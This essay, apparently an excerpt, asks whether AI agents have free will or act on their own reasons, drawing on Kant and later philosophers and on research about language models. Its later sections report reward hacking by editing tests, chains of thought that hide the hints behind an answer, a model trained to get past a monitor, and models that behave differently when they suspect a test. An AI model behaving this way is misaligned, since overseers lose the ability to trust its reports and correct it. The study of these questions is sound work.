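The table's outputs therefore fit the reasons, although no state in the table represents those reasons separately. The table passes a test of responsiveness based only on outputs, but it is not receptive to reasons if receptivity requires recognising them. It can print "I would refuse again" without having any attitude towards its motives. It can also print Sellars's principle without deriving anything from it.

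In the other case, the machine has no program. A pharmacist in another town watches the customers through a camera and opens the drawers by radio. This time someone does recognise the danger and refuse because of it, but that someone is the pharmacist, not the machine. The machine is her puppet, and it doesn't even satisfy the clause about steps in the definition of relative spontaneity, because she causes its every movement from outside. Block's machine does satisfy that clause, since each reply follows from the customer's words, the machine's state and its table.

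The puppet also raises the problem of boundaries that came up with the turnspit. If a computer that does nothing but control the machine replaces the distant pharmacist, it is natural to count the computer as part of the machine, like a brain in another town. The pharmacist counted as an outsider because she had a life and purposes of her own and used the machine to serve them, not because she was far away.

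### Baker's argument from the first person

The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, argued that better organisation would never turn a computer into an agent. Her argument is short:

1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. To form intentions, it must have an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines have no such perspective.
4. So machines are not agents.

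A story about a millionaire, J. Johnson, illustrates what "irreducible" means. Kidnappers hit Johnson on the head, and he forgets who he is and finds work on a sheep farm. He learns from the newspaper that the missing J. Johnson is wealthy, but he doesn't believe that he himself is. Then he wins the lottery and reads that Johnson's business has collapsed. Now he believes that he is wealthy and that J. Johnson is poor. So even for Johnson, the thought "I am wealthy" is different from any thought about J. Johnson.

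Baker argues that forming an intention requires first-person thought. If the farmer read that J. Johnson ought to go home to his family, he could agree completely and keep feeding the sheep. To intend to go home, he has to connect going home with himself, thinking of himself as "I".

Baker thinks that when a computer prints "I", the word works only as a name for the computer. A woman who complains of heartburn may be having a heart attack, but she can't be wrong about whose chest hurts, whereas a computer could answer every question about "I" as if it were a different computer. Baker adds that we never need first-person language to describe a computer's states. A refrigerator that defrosts itself, for instance, only defrosts a refrigerator that happens to be itself. A programmer couldn't supply what is missing either, because no rule leads from facts about someone to the realisation that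 one is that person. Oedipus, for example, knew a good deal about the killing of Laius before he realised that he was the killer.

The second premise is convincing, but the third is less so. Suppose the pharmacy belongs to a chain, and head office sends all its machines a message that machine 7 contains a bad batch and must lock its drawer. Machine 7 can store this message and pass it on without locking anything. It locks the drawer only if something in it connects "machine 7" with the drawer it controls. Storing a fact about machine 7 and using that fact to control its own drawer are different states with different effects, and they differ roughly as Johnson's two beliefs do. Baker would say that the connection merely gives the machine another name for itself. But the command that turns the lock works on whatever drawer is attached to the machine, without using a name.

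The example of the computer that mixes up "I" is also weaker evidence than Baker needs, because a person learning English could use "I" to mean "you" and still have a first-person perspective. Baker's argument about rules, that inferring a first-person belief requires earlier first-person beliefs, applies to people too. If so, nobody acquired their earliest first-person beliefs by inference, and children must get them in some other way, perhaps as their brains grow. A machine might then get them from how it is built. Baker rejects the suggestion that better hardware would help because third-person language will always suffice to describe a computer, but that assumes what is in dispute.

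An agent that treats a reason as its own must be self-conscious, which takes far more than locking the right drawer. It must be able to think that it would be the one selling the ibuprofen, and perhaps also that it is the one judging the sale to be dangerous.

### A Kantian standard for robots

Lisa Benossi and Sven Bernecker defend a higher standard in a chapter of *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), edited by Kim and Schönecker. They ask whether a robot could be a moral agent in Kant's sense, which requires a will, the capacity to act according to one's representation of a law. They think it implausible that robots do this rather than follow rules blindly. A new assistant who refuses a sale whenever a red label appears on the screen follows a rule about dangerous medicines, but he doesn't act on the thought that nobody should sell them.

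A Kantian agent must also be autonomous, which means giving itself the moral law. Scholars disagree about what this involves. Benossi and Bernecker adopt a modest interpretation from Pauline Kleingeld and Marcus Willaschek, on which people are the source of the moral law's binding force but don't invent the law. They think a robot could not give itself the law in a stronger sense, because the law would come from "an alien hand" whether engineers wrote it or the robot learned it. They think a robot also fails the modest standard, because robots seem unable to make the law valid for themselves.

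Benossi and Bernecker add a requirement about feeling. For Kant, God's will never conflicts with reason, but a robot's rules can conflict, as when a self-driving car has to trade its passenger's comfort against someone's life. In this respect robots resemble human beings, whom the moral law affects through certain feelings. Kant lists moral feeling, conscience, love of one's neighbour and respect for oneself. For him, conscience concerns whether a person has submitted her action to the judgement of her own reason. The pharmacist who never looked at the record may have a guilty conscience even if the customer comes to no harm. Benossi and Bernecker conclude that nobody has any idea how to build a robot that meets all these conditions.

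The remark about the alien hand is a version of the objection that someone else fixed the program, and it would count equally against people. The modest standard avoids that problem, but the chapter doesn't explain what people do when they make a law valid for themselves. If they do what Sellars called affirming the premise, a robot would have to derive its refusals from a principle and let that principle outweigh its other aims. That is demanding, but not obviously impossible. The requirement about feeling is harder to assess. Something must give the law its weight in a conflict, but whether an agent has to feel that weight is an open question.

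### Autonomy as having two explanations

By contrast, Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, defines behaviour as autonomous if we can explain it by natural causes or an algorithm and can also reasonably explain it by reasons the agent gives for it. A mosquito's bite has only a biological explanation. A hiccup is not an action either, but holding one's breath to stop the hiccups is, because the person has a reason for doing it, even if not a very good one.

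Hooker's example is a household robot that neglects the dishes. When its owner asks why, it answers that its joints are starting to rust and that its mechanic advised it to avoid water until it gets a rustproof coating. If the owner can routinely deal with the robot like this, Hooker says, he can rationally regard it as an agent, even if he knows its program well enough to have predicted the refusal. The robot doesn't need a reason for each arm movement, since people also act from habit when they drive or brush their teeth.

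This view has the advantage of requiring neither a break in the chain of causes nor a self outside time. But the reasons a robot gives may not be the reasons it acts on. Suppose a faulty battery makes it stop near the sink, and a separate program composes plausible excuses. The conversation about rust could be exactly the same. Hooker requires that it be reasonable to attribute the reasons to the robot, and he asks for machines transparent enough to let us discern them. An owner who discovered the separate program would therefore have to stop attributing those reasons to the robot. But then the robot's agency depends on how its reasons are connected with its behaviour, and the conversation is only evidence of that connection, since Block's table would also converse very well.

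Hooker also argues that every genuine action is ethical. Someone who lies for convenience adopts a policy that everyone with the same reason should lie. If everyone followed it, nobody would believe the lies, so the liar's reasons undermine themselves and can't explain what he does. For Hooker, the lie is therefore mere behaviour, and a truly autonomous machine would never tell it. Sellars's account is more plausible here. The pharmacist who sells the ibuprofen for profit has an intelligible reason, and her customer will blame her because the sale was her own action. Hooker partly accepts that his account conflicts with this kind of blame, since he thinks ethics would do better without the notion of responsibility.

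### List's three conditions

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, also starts from explanation, but treats it only as evidence. A driving licence is a sign that someone can drive, but the ability doesn't consist in having the licence. Likewise, if we explain a system best as an agent that makes choices, that is good evidence that it really is one. A system has free will, on this account, if and only if it meets three conditions:

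- It acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- It has alternative courses of action to choose from.
- Its beliefs, desires or intentions are the causes that make the difference to what it does.

A state makes the difference to an action if the action would not have happened without that state, and would still have happened with it in other similar circumstances. The record of warfarin makes the difference to the machine's refusal, but the exact electrical state of its chips does not, because the machine would still have refused if that state had been slightly different. List concludes that a low-level description of a system can be complete and still fail to identify the cause we are looking for.

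List treats alternatives in a similar way. Suppose a machine's beliefs and goals make up a state $M$, which either of two electrical states, $m_1$ and $m_2$, can realise. The machine will sell if it is in $m_1$ and refuse if it is in $m_2$. Each electrical state determines what happens next, but $M$ leaves both outcomes possible. List thinks that possibility at the level of beliefs and goals is the kind that matters for free will, so a deterministic program doesn't rule out free will.

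But the fall of a die is open in the same sense if we describe the throw only roughly. And if a stray electrical detail settles whether the machine sells, the outcome looks more like luck than choice. List can answer that dice fail his other two conditions, and that a free choice can be highly predictable. He dislikes alcohol, for example, and always orders something else, though he could order wine. His account is a reasonable one of what people ordinarily mean by having a choice, but it doesn't answer Kant's argument from the past, because the machine's earlier states still settle what it will do each time.

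List ascribes free will to a system that selects among options only if treating it as an agent explains it clearly better than the alternatives do. We could describe a chess computer as choosing the best move, but we could equally describe it as a fixed function from one position to the next. The pharmacy's ordinary machine fails this test too, because its list of dangerous pairs explains all its refusals. Block's machine is harder to exclude. Its mechanism is as easy to state as the chess computer's, but nobody could use its table to predict anything, so in practice people would have to explain its replies by beliefs that it doesn't have. List allows that a system may count as an agent if it is too complex for other explanations to be feasible. To exclude Block's machine, he would have to say that a belief explains behaviour only if something inside the system corresponds to it.

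In List's view, a system that acts only when someone prompts it can be free while it is active, just as an animal that hibernates can be free while it is awake. He also thinks that free will doesn't require consciousness. Besides free will, moral responsibility requires the capacity for moral thought, which other animals largely lack. He concludes that AI systems can have free will in this sense, but leaves open whether any existing system does. His three conditions ensure that states representing reasons cause what the system does, but they don't require the system to ask whether its goals are worth pursuing. Frankfurt and Sellars thought that asking this question distinguishes making motives one's own from merely having them.

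### The Apperception Engine

In *The Apperception Engine*, the computer scientist Richard Evans (2022) describes a program that writes its own rules. He built it by reading the *Critique of Pure Reason* as a specification for a thinking system. The program receives a series of sensor readings and has to turn them into an account of objects that last through time and change according to laws.

The program has four parts, each modelled on one of Kant's faculties. Sensibility receives the readings. Imagination connects them, for instance by grouping those that belong to the same moment. The power of judgement uses a small neural network to sort them under general concepts. The capacity to judge produces rules. The program may combine readings, concepts and rules in any way that satisfies the conditions of unity Evans takes from Kant. One condition is that if one state of an object follows another,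 some rule must account for the change.

In one experiment, the program received 50 noisy readings from two light sensors, $a$ and $b$, with no information about which were simultaneous. Each of the 49 pairs of neighbouring readings could belong to one moment or to two successive moments, so there were $2^{49}$ possibilities, about 563 trillion. The program produced an account in which a sensor is always in one of two states, $p$ or $q$, and added a third sensor, $c$, which didn't exist.

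| Moment | Sensor $a$ | Sensor $b$ | Invented sensor $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $p$ | $p$ | $q$ |
| 2 | $q$ | $p$ | $p$ |
| 3 | $p$ | $q$ | $p$ |
| 4 | $p$ | $p$ | $q$ |

The program placed the three sensors, two real and one invented, in a ring and found two rules. A sensor in state $q$ changes to $p$, and its neighbour then changes to $q$. The invented sensor accounts for $q$ when neither real sensor is in that state. Astronomers reasoned similarly when they inferred an unseen planet from the movements of Uranus.

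A programmer wrote the restaurant program's rule about allergens, but nobody wrote the rules about the ring. Evans sees this as an instance of the freedom Kant attributed to the mind. On Evans's reading of Kant, the mind constructs the program it then executes, and it may construct any rules that satisfy the conditions of unity. Evans doesn't think these conditions are imposed from outside, because without them there would be no single thinker to construct the rules.

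This is a good reply about the conditions of unity, but those conditions don't determine which account the program adopts. It could also have satisfied them by counting every reading as $p$ and concluding that nothing ever changes. It selects the ring because Evans gave it a preference for finer distinctions, along with one for shorter theories. These preferences and the search method are its meta-rule, which it never revises. By the definition taken from Kant's watch, the engine has only relative spontaneity, although it works out much more of its thinking for itself than in the restaurant.

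The engine also never acts. Evans's chapter sets volitions and intentions aside and models only thought that tries to make sense of the world. The pharmacist wants to know about warfarin because she cares what happens to her customer, but the engine has no use for the knowledge that $q$ will reach sensor $b$ next. Compston (2024), reviewing the collection, takes Evans to claim that an AI built on Kant's plan could be a person in at least some essential respects. The experiment supports the idea that a program can unify what it receives under rules of its own making. In Kant's moral sense, though, a person is someone to whom we can impute actions, and the engine performs no actions that we could impute to it.

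### What relative spontaneity supplies

Relative spontaneity excludes the puppet, but it doesn't guarantee that a system has any reasons, since a watch has it too.

| Condition | Does relative spontaneity meet it? | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| No outside cause produces each step | Yes | Nothing |
| A state that represents the reason causes the action | Left open | A representation that affects behaviour wherever it is relevant |
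| The system responds to reasons and treats them as counting for or against an action | Left open | The ability to weigh reasons and to drop those that turn out to be false |
| The system endorses its motives | Left open | Some control over which motives move it |
| The system thinks of the action as its own | Left open | A first-person perspective |
| The system acts for the sake of a principle | Left open | A general principle that it affirms and that can outweigh its other aims |
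| Nothing outside the system fixed its inner principle | No | Absolute spontaneity |
| No earlier cause determines the action | No | Transcendental freedom |

The pharmacist could meet every condition the table leaves open even if her teachers, her parents and her genes fixed how she weighs a risk against a sale. Whether a machine could also meet them depends on how it is organised, and the idea of relative spontaneity doesn't rule it out. Acting for the sake of a principle is the hardest of these conditions to assess. Kant would say that she can't truly affirm a principle if earlier causes determine her to. On O'Shea's reading of Sellars, she can still affirm it, as long as she refuses the sale because the principle requires it and would have refused even if she had disliked the customer or needed the money.

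## Language models and AI agents tested against these conditions

Suppose the pharmacy replaces the list in its vending machine with a language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict how text continues. A customer types that he takes warfarin and would like some ibuprofen. The model writes that the two are dangerous together and keeps the drawer shut. Its reply reads much like the pharmacist's, but a reply from Block's table would too, so we have to look at how the model produces its replies to find out which conditions it meets.

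### How a language model writes

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes all the text so far and calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. After "Ibuprofen with warfarin is", it might give "dangerous" a probability of 60%, "risky" 25%, and thousands of other tokens the rest. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. If $t_1, \ldots, t_n$ are the tokens so far, and $W$ stands for the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training has adjusted, then

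$$t_{n+1} \sim p_W(\,\cdot \mid t_1, \ldots, t_n)$$

which means that the next token is a draw from probabilities that depend on the weights and on everything already in the text.

In the watch, the next state was $P(s)$. In a language model, the state is the text so far, and the inner principle is the weights together with the procedure for drawing a token. The draw is usually random, but that doesn't make the reply any more the model's own. Once the customer has sent his message, nobody adds any input until the reply is complete, so the model satisfies the clause about steps in the definition of relative spontaneity.

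The model also differs from Block's table because its weights fit on a few disks, which are far too small to hold such a table, so it has to work out most of what it writes. Because the same weights contribute to every conversation, something in them could guide what the model writes about warfarin wherever the drug comes up, but experiments are needed to find out whether anything does.

### Forty calls and forty-one inputs

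An AI agent is a language model that can also act, for instance by running programs or opening files. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes the usual arrangement in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A second program, the scaffold, gives the model tools and manages a loop in which the model writes text that ends in a command, the scaffold carries out the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

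The numbers in this example are invented. The pharmacy's owner types one instruction asking an agent to find out why the website offers medicines that have run out, and to fix the problem. The agent opens a file, changes a line, runs a test, reads the error message and tries again. The scaffold calls the model 40 times, and each time the model writes 500 tokens and gets one tool result. The fortieth result shows that the website works, so the scaffold ends the run.

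$$40 \times 500 = 20{,}000 \text{ generation steps} \qquad 1 + 40 = 41 \text{ outside inputs}$$

The agent takes nearly 500 steps for every input, and only one input comes from a person. At each step it is far more independent than a puppet.

But a mechanical watch that ticks five times a second takes 432,000 steps in a day on one winding, and nobody thinks this makes it more self-determining than the agent. The ratio shows how rarely the outside world intervenes, not how much of what the system does is determined from outside.

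| What shapes the run | How the count treats it | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The trained weights | Leaves them out | The probabilities at all 20,000 steps |
| The owner's instruction | Counts it as one input | The aim of the whole run |
| The environment, through tool results | Counts 40 inputs | Facts about the website that the model could not have worked out |
| The scaffold | Leaves it out | The available tools and the rule for stopping |

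The tool results are the hardest to classify. They come from outside the model, but the model's own commands determined which ones it got. Similarly, a woman looking for her keys chooses to look on the chair but doesn't choose what she sees there. If we counted the pharmacy's computer as part of the agent, the 40 results would come from inside the agent and only the instruction would be an outside input, so the classification depends on where we draw the boundary, as it did for the turnspit.

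The weights matter most for the clause about origin. Developers choose a large body of text, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model predicts that text better. Further training then rewards some kinds of reply over others. No engineer writes a rule about warfarin, but this process still fixes $W$ from outside the model, and in this example $W$ doesn't change during the run. The agent therefore has only relative spontaneity. A system with an outside origin might still act on reasons of its own, so each condition for doing that still needs testing.

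### How long a task an agent can complete

Current agents can do much longer jobs than repairing a website. METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), gives time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and on METR's largely software tasks it now doubles about every 3.6 months.

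A time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can do. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If $t$ is how long a task takes a person, the curve has roughly this form:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

Here $h$ is the time horizon, the value of $t$ at which the probability of success is one half, and $b$ describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A 27-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every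 time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The exact figures are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks barely changes the doubling time, but that a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Agents also do worse on everyday work than on METR's tasks. According to *Research acceleration*, published by OpenAI, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The 80% standard is stricter than METR's 50%, which explains some of the gap. METR's tasks are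 also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and a definite test of success.

Completing a long task is some evidence that an agent responds to reasons. METR's typical example is repairing a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. An agent that ignored its test results would make no progress. A defender of machine agency can say that an agent that completes the repair treats a failed test as counting against its theory of the fault, and drops the theory.

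A sceptic can accept this and point out that all these reasons concern means. Whoever set the task chose the goal. Suppose the website agent discovers halfway through that the site sells forged prescriptions. It might finish the repair anyway, or it might stop and refuse. Refusing looks more like acting on a principle, but a test that scored only the repair would count it as a failure and shorten the agent's horizon. So task length measures operating independence, meaning how much an agent can get done without help, rather than whether the agent has made its goals its own.

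An agent may also get the score without doing the task, for example by editing a test so that it passes. METR's reviewers check runs for these reward hacks. To tell one from a real repair, they have to look at how the agent got its result.

### Hints that the written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text would be a convenient record of a model's operative reasons if it were accurate. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a test of that accuracy on two early reasoning models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1.

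The researchers asked each model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. In one example, Claude answered D without a hint and C with one. The hint had changed the answer, so the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. On average, Claude mentioned a hint it had used 25% of the time, and R1 did so 39% of the time. For the more worrying hints, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

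The chains of thought that left out the hint were on average longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Training a version of Claude to rely more on its written reasoning in difficult mathematics and programming problems at first made it mention the hint more often, but the rate then levelled off at 28% on one set of exam questions and 20% on another.

In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. It learned to do so in more than 99% of cases, yet in most of the test settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Often it argued for the wrong answer instead. In one example, the question asked what increases the risk of cancer, and the hint pointed to fish. The model argued at length that fish was the right answer and never mentioned the hint.

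This gives the sceptic a good case that a model's stated reason may not be the one it acted on. The model resembles the manager who rejects an applicant because of her surname but cites her lack of experience. If a model can argue persuasively for an answer it chose because of a hint, its arguments are weak evidence of why it chose any answer.

A defender can reply that the questions were easy enough for the models to answer without any written reasoning, as Anthropic acknowledges. On a harder problem, a model may need to write out its intermediate results, and the text is then more likely to contain what the answer depends on. A chain of thought is also part of the input for every later token, whereas the manager writes his justification after he has decided. Researchers can therefore alter a step in the text and see whether the answer changes, which would test more directly whether the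 answer depended on that step.

Leaving out a hint also doesn't make the rest of an explanation false. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, reports a study by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who found that a hint can influence the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the test for mentioning the hint counted as accurate on other measures. Someone who hears that the answer is fish might look for evidence about fish, find some, and believe it. The evidence she states would then be part of why she gave the answer, even though she didn't mention what made her look for it. This defence is weaker for the reward experiment, where the model sometimes switched abruptly from the correct answer to the rewarded one without any justification.

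### Whether reading the reasoning helps

More recent work tests whether a model's written reasoning helps someone else predict or detect what the model does. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that a monitor that reads the chain of thought generally catches more misbehaviour than one that sees only the model's actions, and that longer chains of thought usually reveal more. This favours the defender, because text unrelated to the model's behaviour would not help a monitor detect misbehaviour.

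Seeing an agent's reasoning doesn't always help, though, and can make its violations harder to catch. The UK's AI Security Institute had one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, check records of what another, GPT-6 Astra, had done in a simulation. Exame reports that the checking model missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. The reasoning may have made the violations look justified, but OpenAI's documentation gives neither an explanation nor the number of records.

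Developers may be able to bring the text and the behaviour closer together. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose rewarding a model when its chain of thought carries information about its output. They measure this by mutual information, which for a chain of thought $C$ and an output $Y$ is

$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output before reading the chain of thought and $H(Y \mid C)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The researchers tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, one of them because its training had taught it to get past a monitor. All three became easier to monitor.

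Text can carry information about a model's answer without causing it, just as a falling barometer carries information about a storm without causing it. A model could learn to write text that predicts its answer while something else produces both. A causal role is more plausible for the text than for the barometer, because the text comes before the answer and feeds into it. Still, the measure rewards the connection one would expect between an operative reason and an action without checking that the reason is operative.

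### Reasoning that nobody can read

A model also does a great deal of calculation between tokens, none of which appears in the text. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied two abilities that could make written reasoning less revealing: solving problems without writing any reasoning down, and controlling what the written reasoning contains when asked to.

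They found that models get better at unwritten reasoning as they get better at predicting text in their initial training. Prediction is usually measured by perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between lower perplexity and better unwritten reasoning. Some changes to a model's architecture help too. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly passes its calculations through the same layers more than once, which lets it do more reasoning before it writes a token. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) adapts METR's approach to estimate how long a task models can complete without written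 reasoning.

In March 2026 OpenAI reported that several leading models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought, and that in two families of open models this control fell with further training after the initial stage. OpenAI regarded this as good news, since a model that can't control its reasoning can't easily disguise it. In November, however, Wang and colleagues found that control can increase through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, or through training on text written by other models. They stress that this control is an imperfect measure of how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring to get harder as models improve.

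For the sceptic, this makes the model's stated reasons even less trustworthy. The reasons it actually acts on may lie in calculations that nobody can read, while the model writes whatever training has encouraged it to write.

That is a fair conclusion about the text but not about the model. A woman who adds up a restaurant bill in her head has reasons for her total even if she writes nothing down, and she still has them if she learns to hide her thinking. Unwritten reasoning makes it harder for other people to find out which reasons an agent acts on, but it doesn't settle whether the agent has any. A defender could even count control over one's written reasoning as a small part of the self-control that agency requires, but would then have to find the model's reasons somewhere other than in its words.

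### Planting a thought in a model

Researchers can check a model's report about itself against an internal state that they have created. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey 2026, first appeared in 2025) used a method called concept injection to do this. A language model produces long lists of numbers called activations as it works. Lindsey found the pattern of activations that corresponds to a concept, added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Because Lindsey knew which concept had been injected, the model could not answer correctly just by making plausible guesses about what models are like.

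The models sometimes noticed the injection and named the concept. *Introspection or entropy?*, a critical re-examination, reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did so in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best injection strength and the best place in the model. Any disturbance might make a model more likely to answer "yes", whatever the question. That could explain some reports of noticing something, but not a correct report that the concept was oceans.

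Later experiments suggest that detecting an injection and identifying it are separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on large open models and found that the models could detect an injection even when they could not reliably identify it. Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that models detected a moderate share of injections and never reported one when there was none. The models did best in the helpful assistant role they had learned in later training, which suggests that this training, rather than the initial training to predict text, brings out most of the ability.

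Researchers can also train the ability directly. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a fairly small model that learned to name injected concepts, including some that had never come up in its training, such as a volcano. A sceptic might compare the model to a car with a fuel gauge installed by its maker. The gauge depends on the car's own tank, but nobody concludes that the car knows how much fuel it has. The defender can answer that a fuel gauge measures a single quantity, while this model reported concepts it had not been trained to report.

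The bigger limitation is that noticing a thought differs from knowing what it led to. The pharmacist who refuses the sale knows that warfarin is on her mind and that she is refusing because of it. A model that can tell something is odd, but wrongly guesses "apple", would not reliably report its own reasons.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing whether a model treats an action as its own. Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activations, the model answered more often that the word was intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it.

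This is some evidence against Baker's claim that a computer has no first-person perspective, because the model seems to distinguish what it wrote from what someone else put in its reply, partly by drawing on its own earlier states. The model is easy to fool, but so was Sally, who woke up with another person's values and took them for her own. In both Sally's case and the bread experiment, the interference changed the states that she and the model would have used to detect it. The experiment therefore can't show that the model lacks a perspective of its own, though it does show that a sincere report of having meant something can be wrong.

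### Whether models have stable preferences

To act for the sake of a principle, a system needs something that stays the same from one situation to the next. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for stable preferences by giving language models many pairs of outcomes and asking which of each pair they preferred. They then tried to assign every outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a spread $\sigma_x$ that would predict the choices:

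$$\Pr(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

The function $\Phi$ turns a large positive difference in utility into a probability near 1 and a large negative one into a probability near 0. If a model chose at random, or preferred tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, no set of utilities would predict its choices well. The researchers found that larger and more capable models chose more coherently and had fewer cyclic preferences.

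A defender will regard this as evidence that the models have the goals List requires of a free system. Nobody wrote down a ranking for the models to follow, and one set of utilities predicted their answers to many different questions. Block's table could also give coherent answers, but only if its programmers had coordinated them all in advance.

The sceptic can reply that coherence is easy to achieve without wanting anything. A supermarket's price list, for example, ranks every item without contradiction. The models were also answering a questionnaire, and people's answers to questionnaires can differ greatly from what they do. Some of the choices implied that a life in one country is worth more than a life in another. If a model that makes such choices also writes that all lives matter equally, that principle doesn't explain its choices. The study gives evidence about whether a model's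 preferences are consistent, but the model might never have evaluated them or been able to give them up.

### Whether trained values carry over

A new pharmacy assistant who refuses a sale because of a red label won't know what to do when a dangerous product has no label. The pharmacist will refuse that sale too, because she understands what the label is for. Researchers can look for a similar difference in a model by training it in one kind of situation and testing it in another.

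In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) did this with older versions of Claude. After they trained one model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its rate of misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test in which the model itself faced a fictional dilemma. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training on cases that closely resembled the test raised the test score but didn't improve the results of separate audits.

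The advice experiment is the most interesting for first-person thought. The model learned what other people ought to do and then behaved better itself, unlike Baker's farmer, who didn't apply to himself a conclusion about what J. Johnson ought to do. A defender can take this to show that the model had learned something general enough to apply to itself, like a principle about "any of us".

The sceptic can reply that the model may have learned to write like an admirable character, just as an actor can consistently play an honest man without caring about honesty. The objection would matter a great deal if the good behaviour disappeared whenever the model took on a different role.

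Such failures seem to be common. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote, in an update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over to very different situations, but Lindsey's update suggests that their success is not yet typical. If a pharmacist refused dangerous sales only on weekdays, we would say that she was following a habit or a timetable, not that she objected to harming her customers. A defender can reply that people also apply their principles inconsistently, since many otherwise scrupulously honest people lie about why they missed a party.

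Another problem with tests is that a model may recognise them. Exame reports that in an OpenAI study of six models, the models wrote that they might be in a test in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model. In the sample of real use, the range was 4.6% to 23.5%. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, its good behaviour in tests doesn't show how it will behave in real use.

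According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the models that reasoned most about what their testers wanted obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This surprised the researchers, who had reason to expect the opposite. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the defender can say that something stable underlies the behaviour in both settings. But the gap between the settings suggests that a model's guess about the purpose of a test affects what it does, and the sceptic can say that a model acting for the sake of a principle would be much less influenced by that guess.

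### Why none of these experiments tests absolute spontaneity

In each of these experiments, researchers either change something that reaches the model from outside or observe how the model behaves in conditions that people have arranged. If a researcher adds a hint and the answer changes, she has found an outside cause. If the answer stays the same, she has learned only that this hint wasn't a cause on this occasion, and however many hints fail, something else outside the model could still determine what it does.

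Developers already know that training fixed a model's weights, so they don't need an experiment to find out where its inner principle came from. Experiments on the model's behaviour could not have shown this anyway, because two models with the same weights would leave out the same hints and notice the same injected concepts, even if one got its weights from training and the other had somehow given them to itself.

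Transcendental freedom is even harder to test for, because Kant places it outside time and an experiment can record only events in time. If a researcher found an event with no earlier cause, whether in a model or in a scan of a human brain, she could not tell it from chance.

Researchers could still test whether a principle is self-acquired in the more modest sense, which depends on whether the system has tested it and would give it up. They might train a model on two principles that conflict in rare cases, let it discover the conflict, and see whether it revises one of them for a good reason and keeps to the revision later. The test would need more than one conversation, because a model that revised its principle only in the text would begin the next conversation with the same weights and no record of the change.
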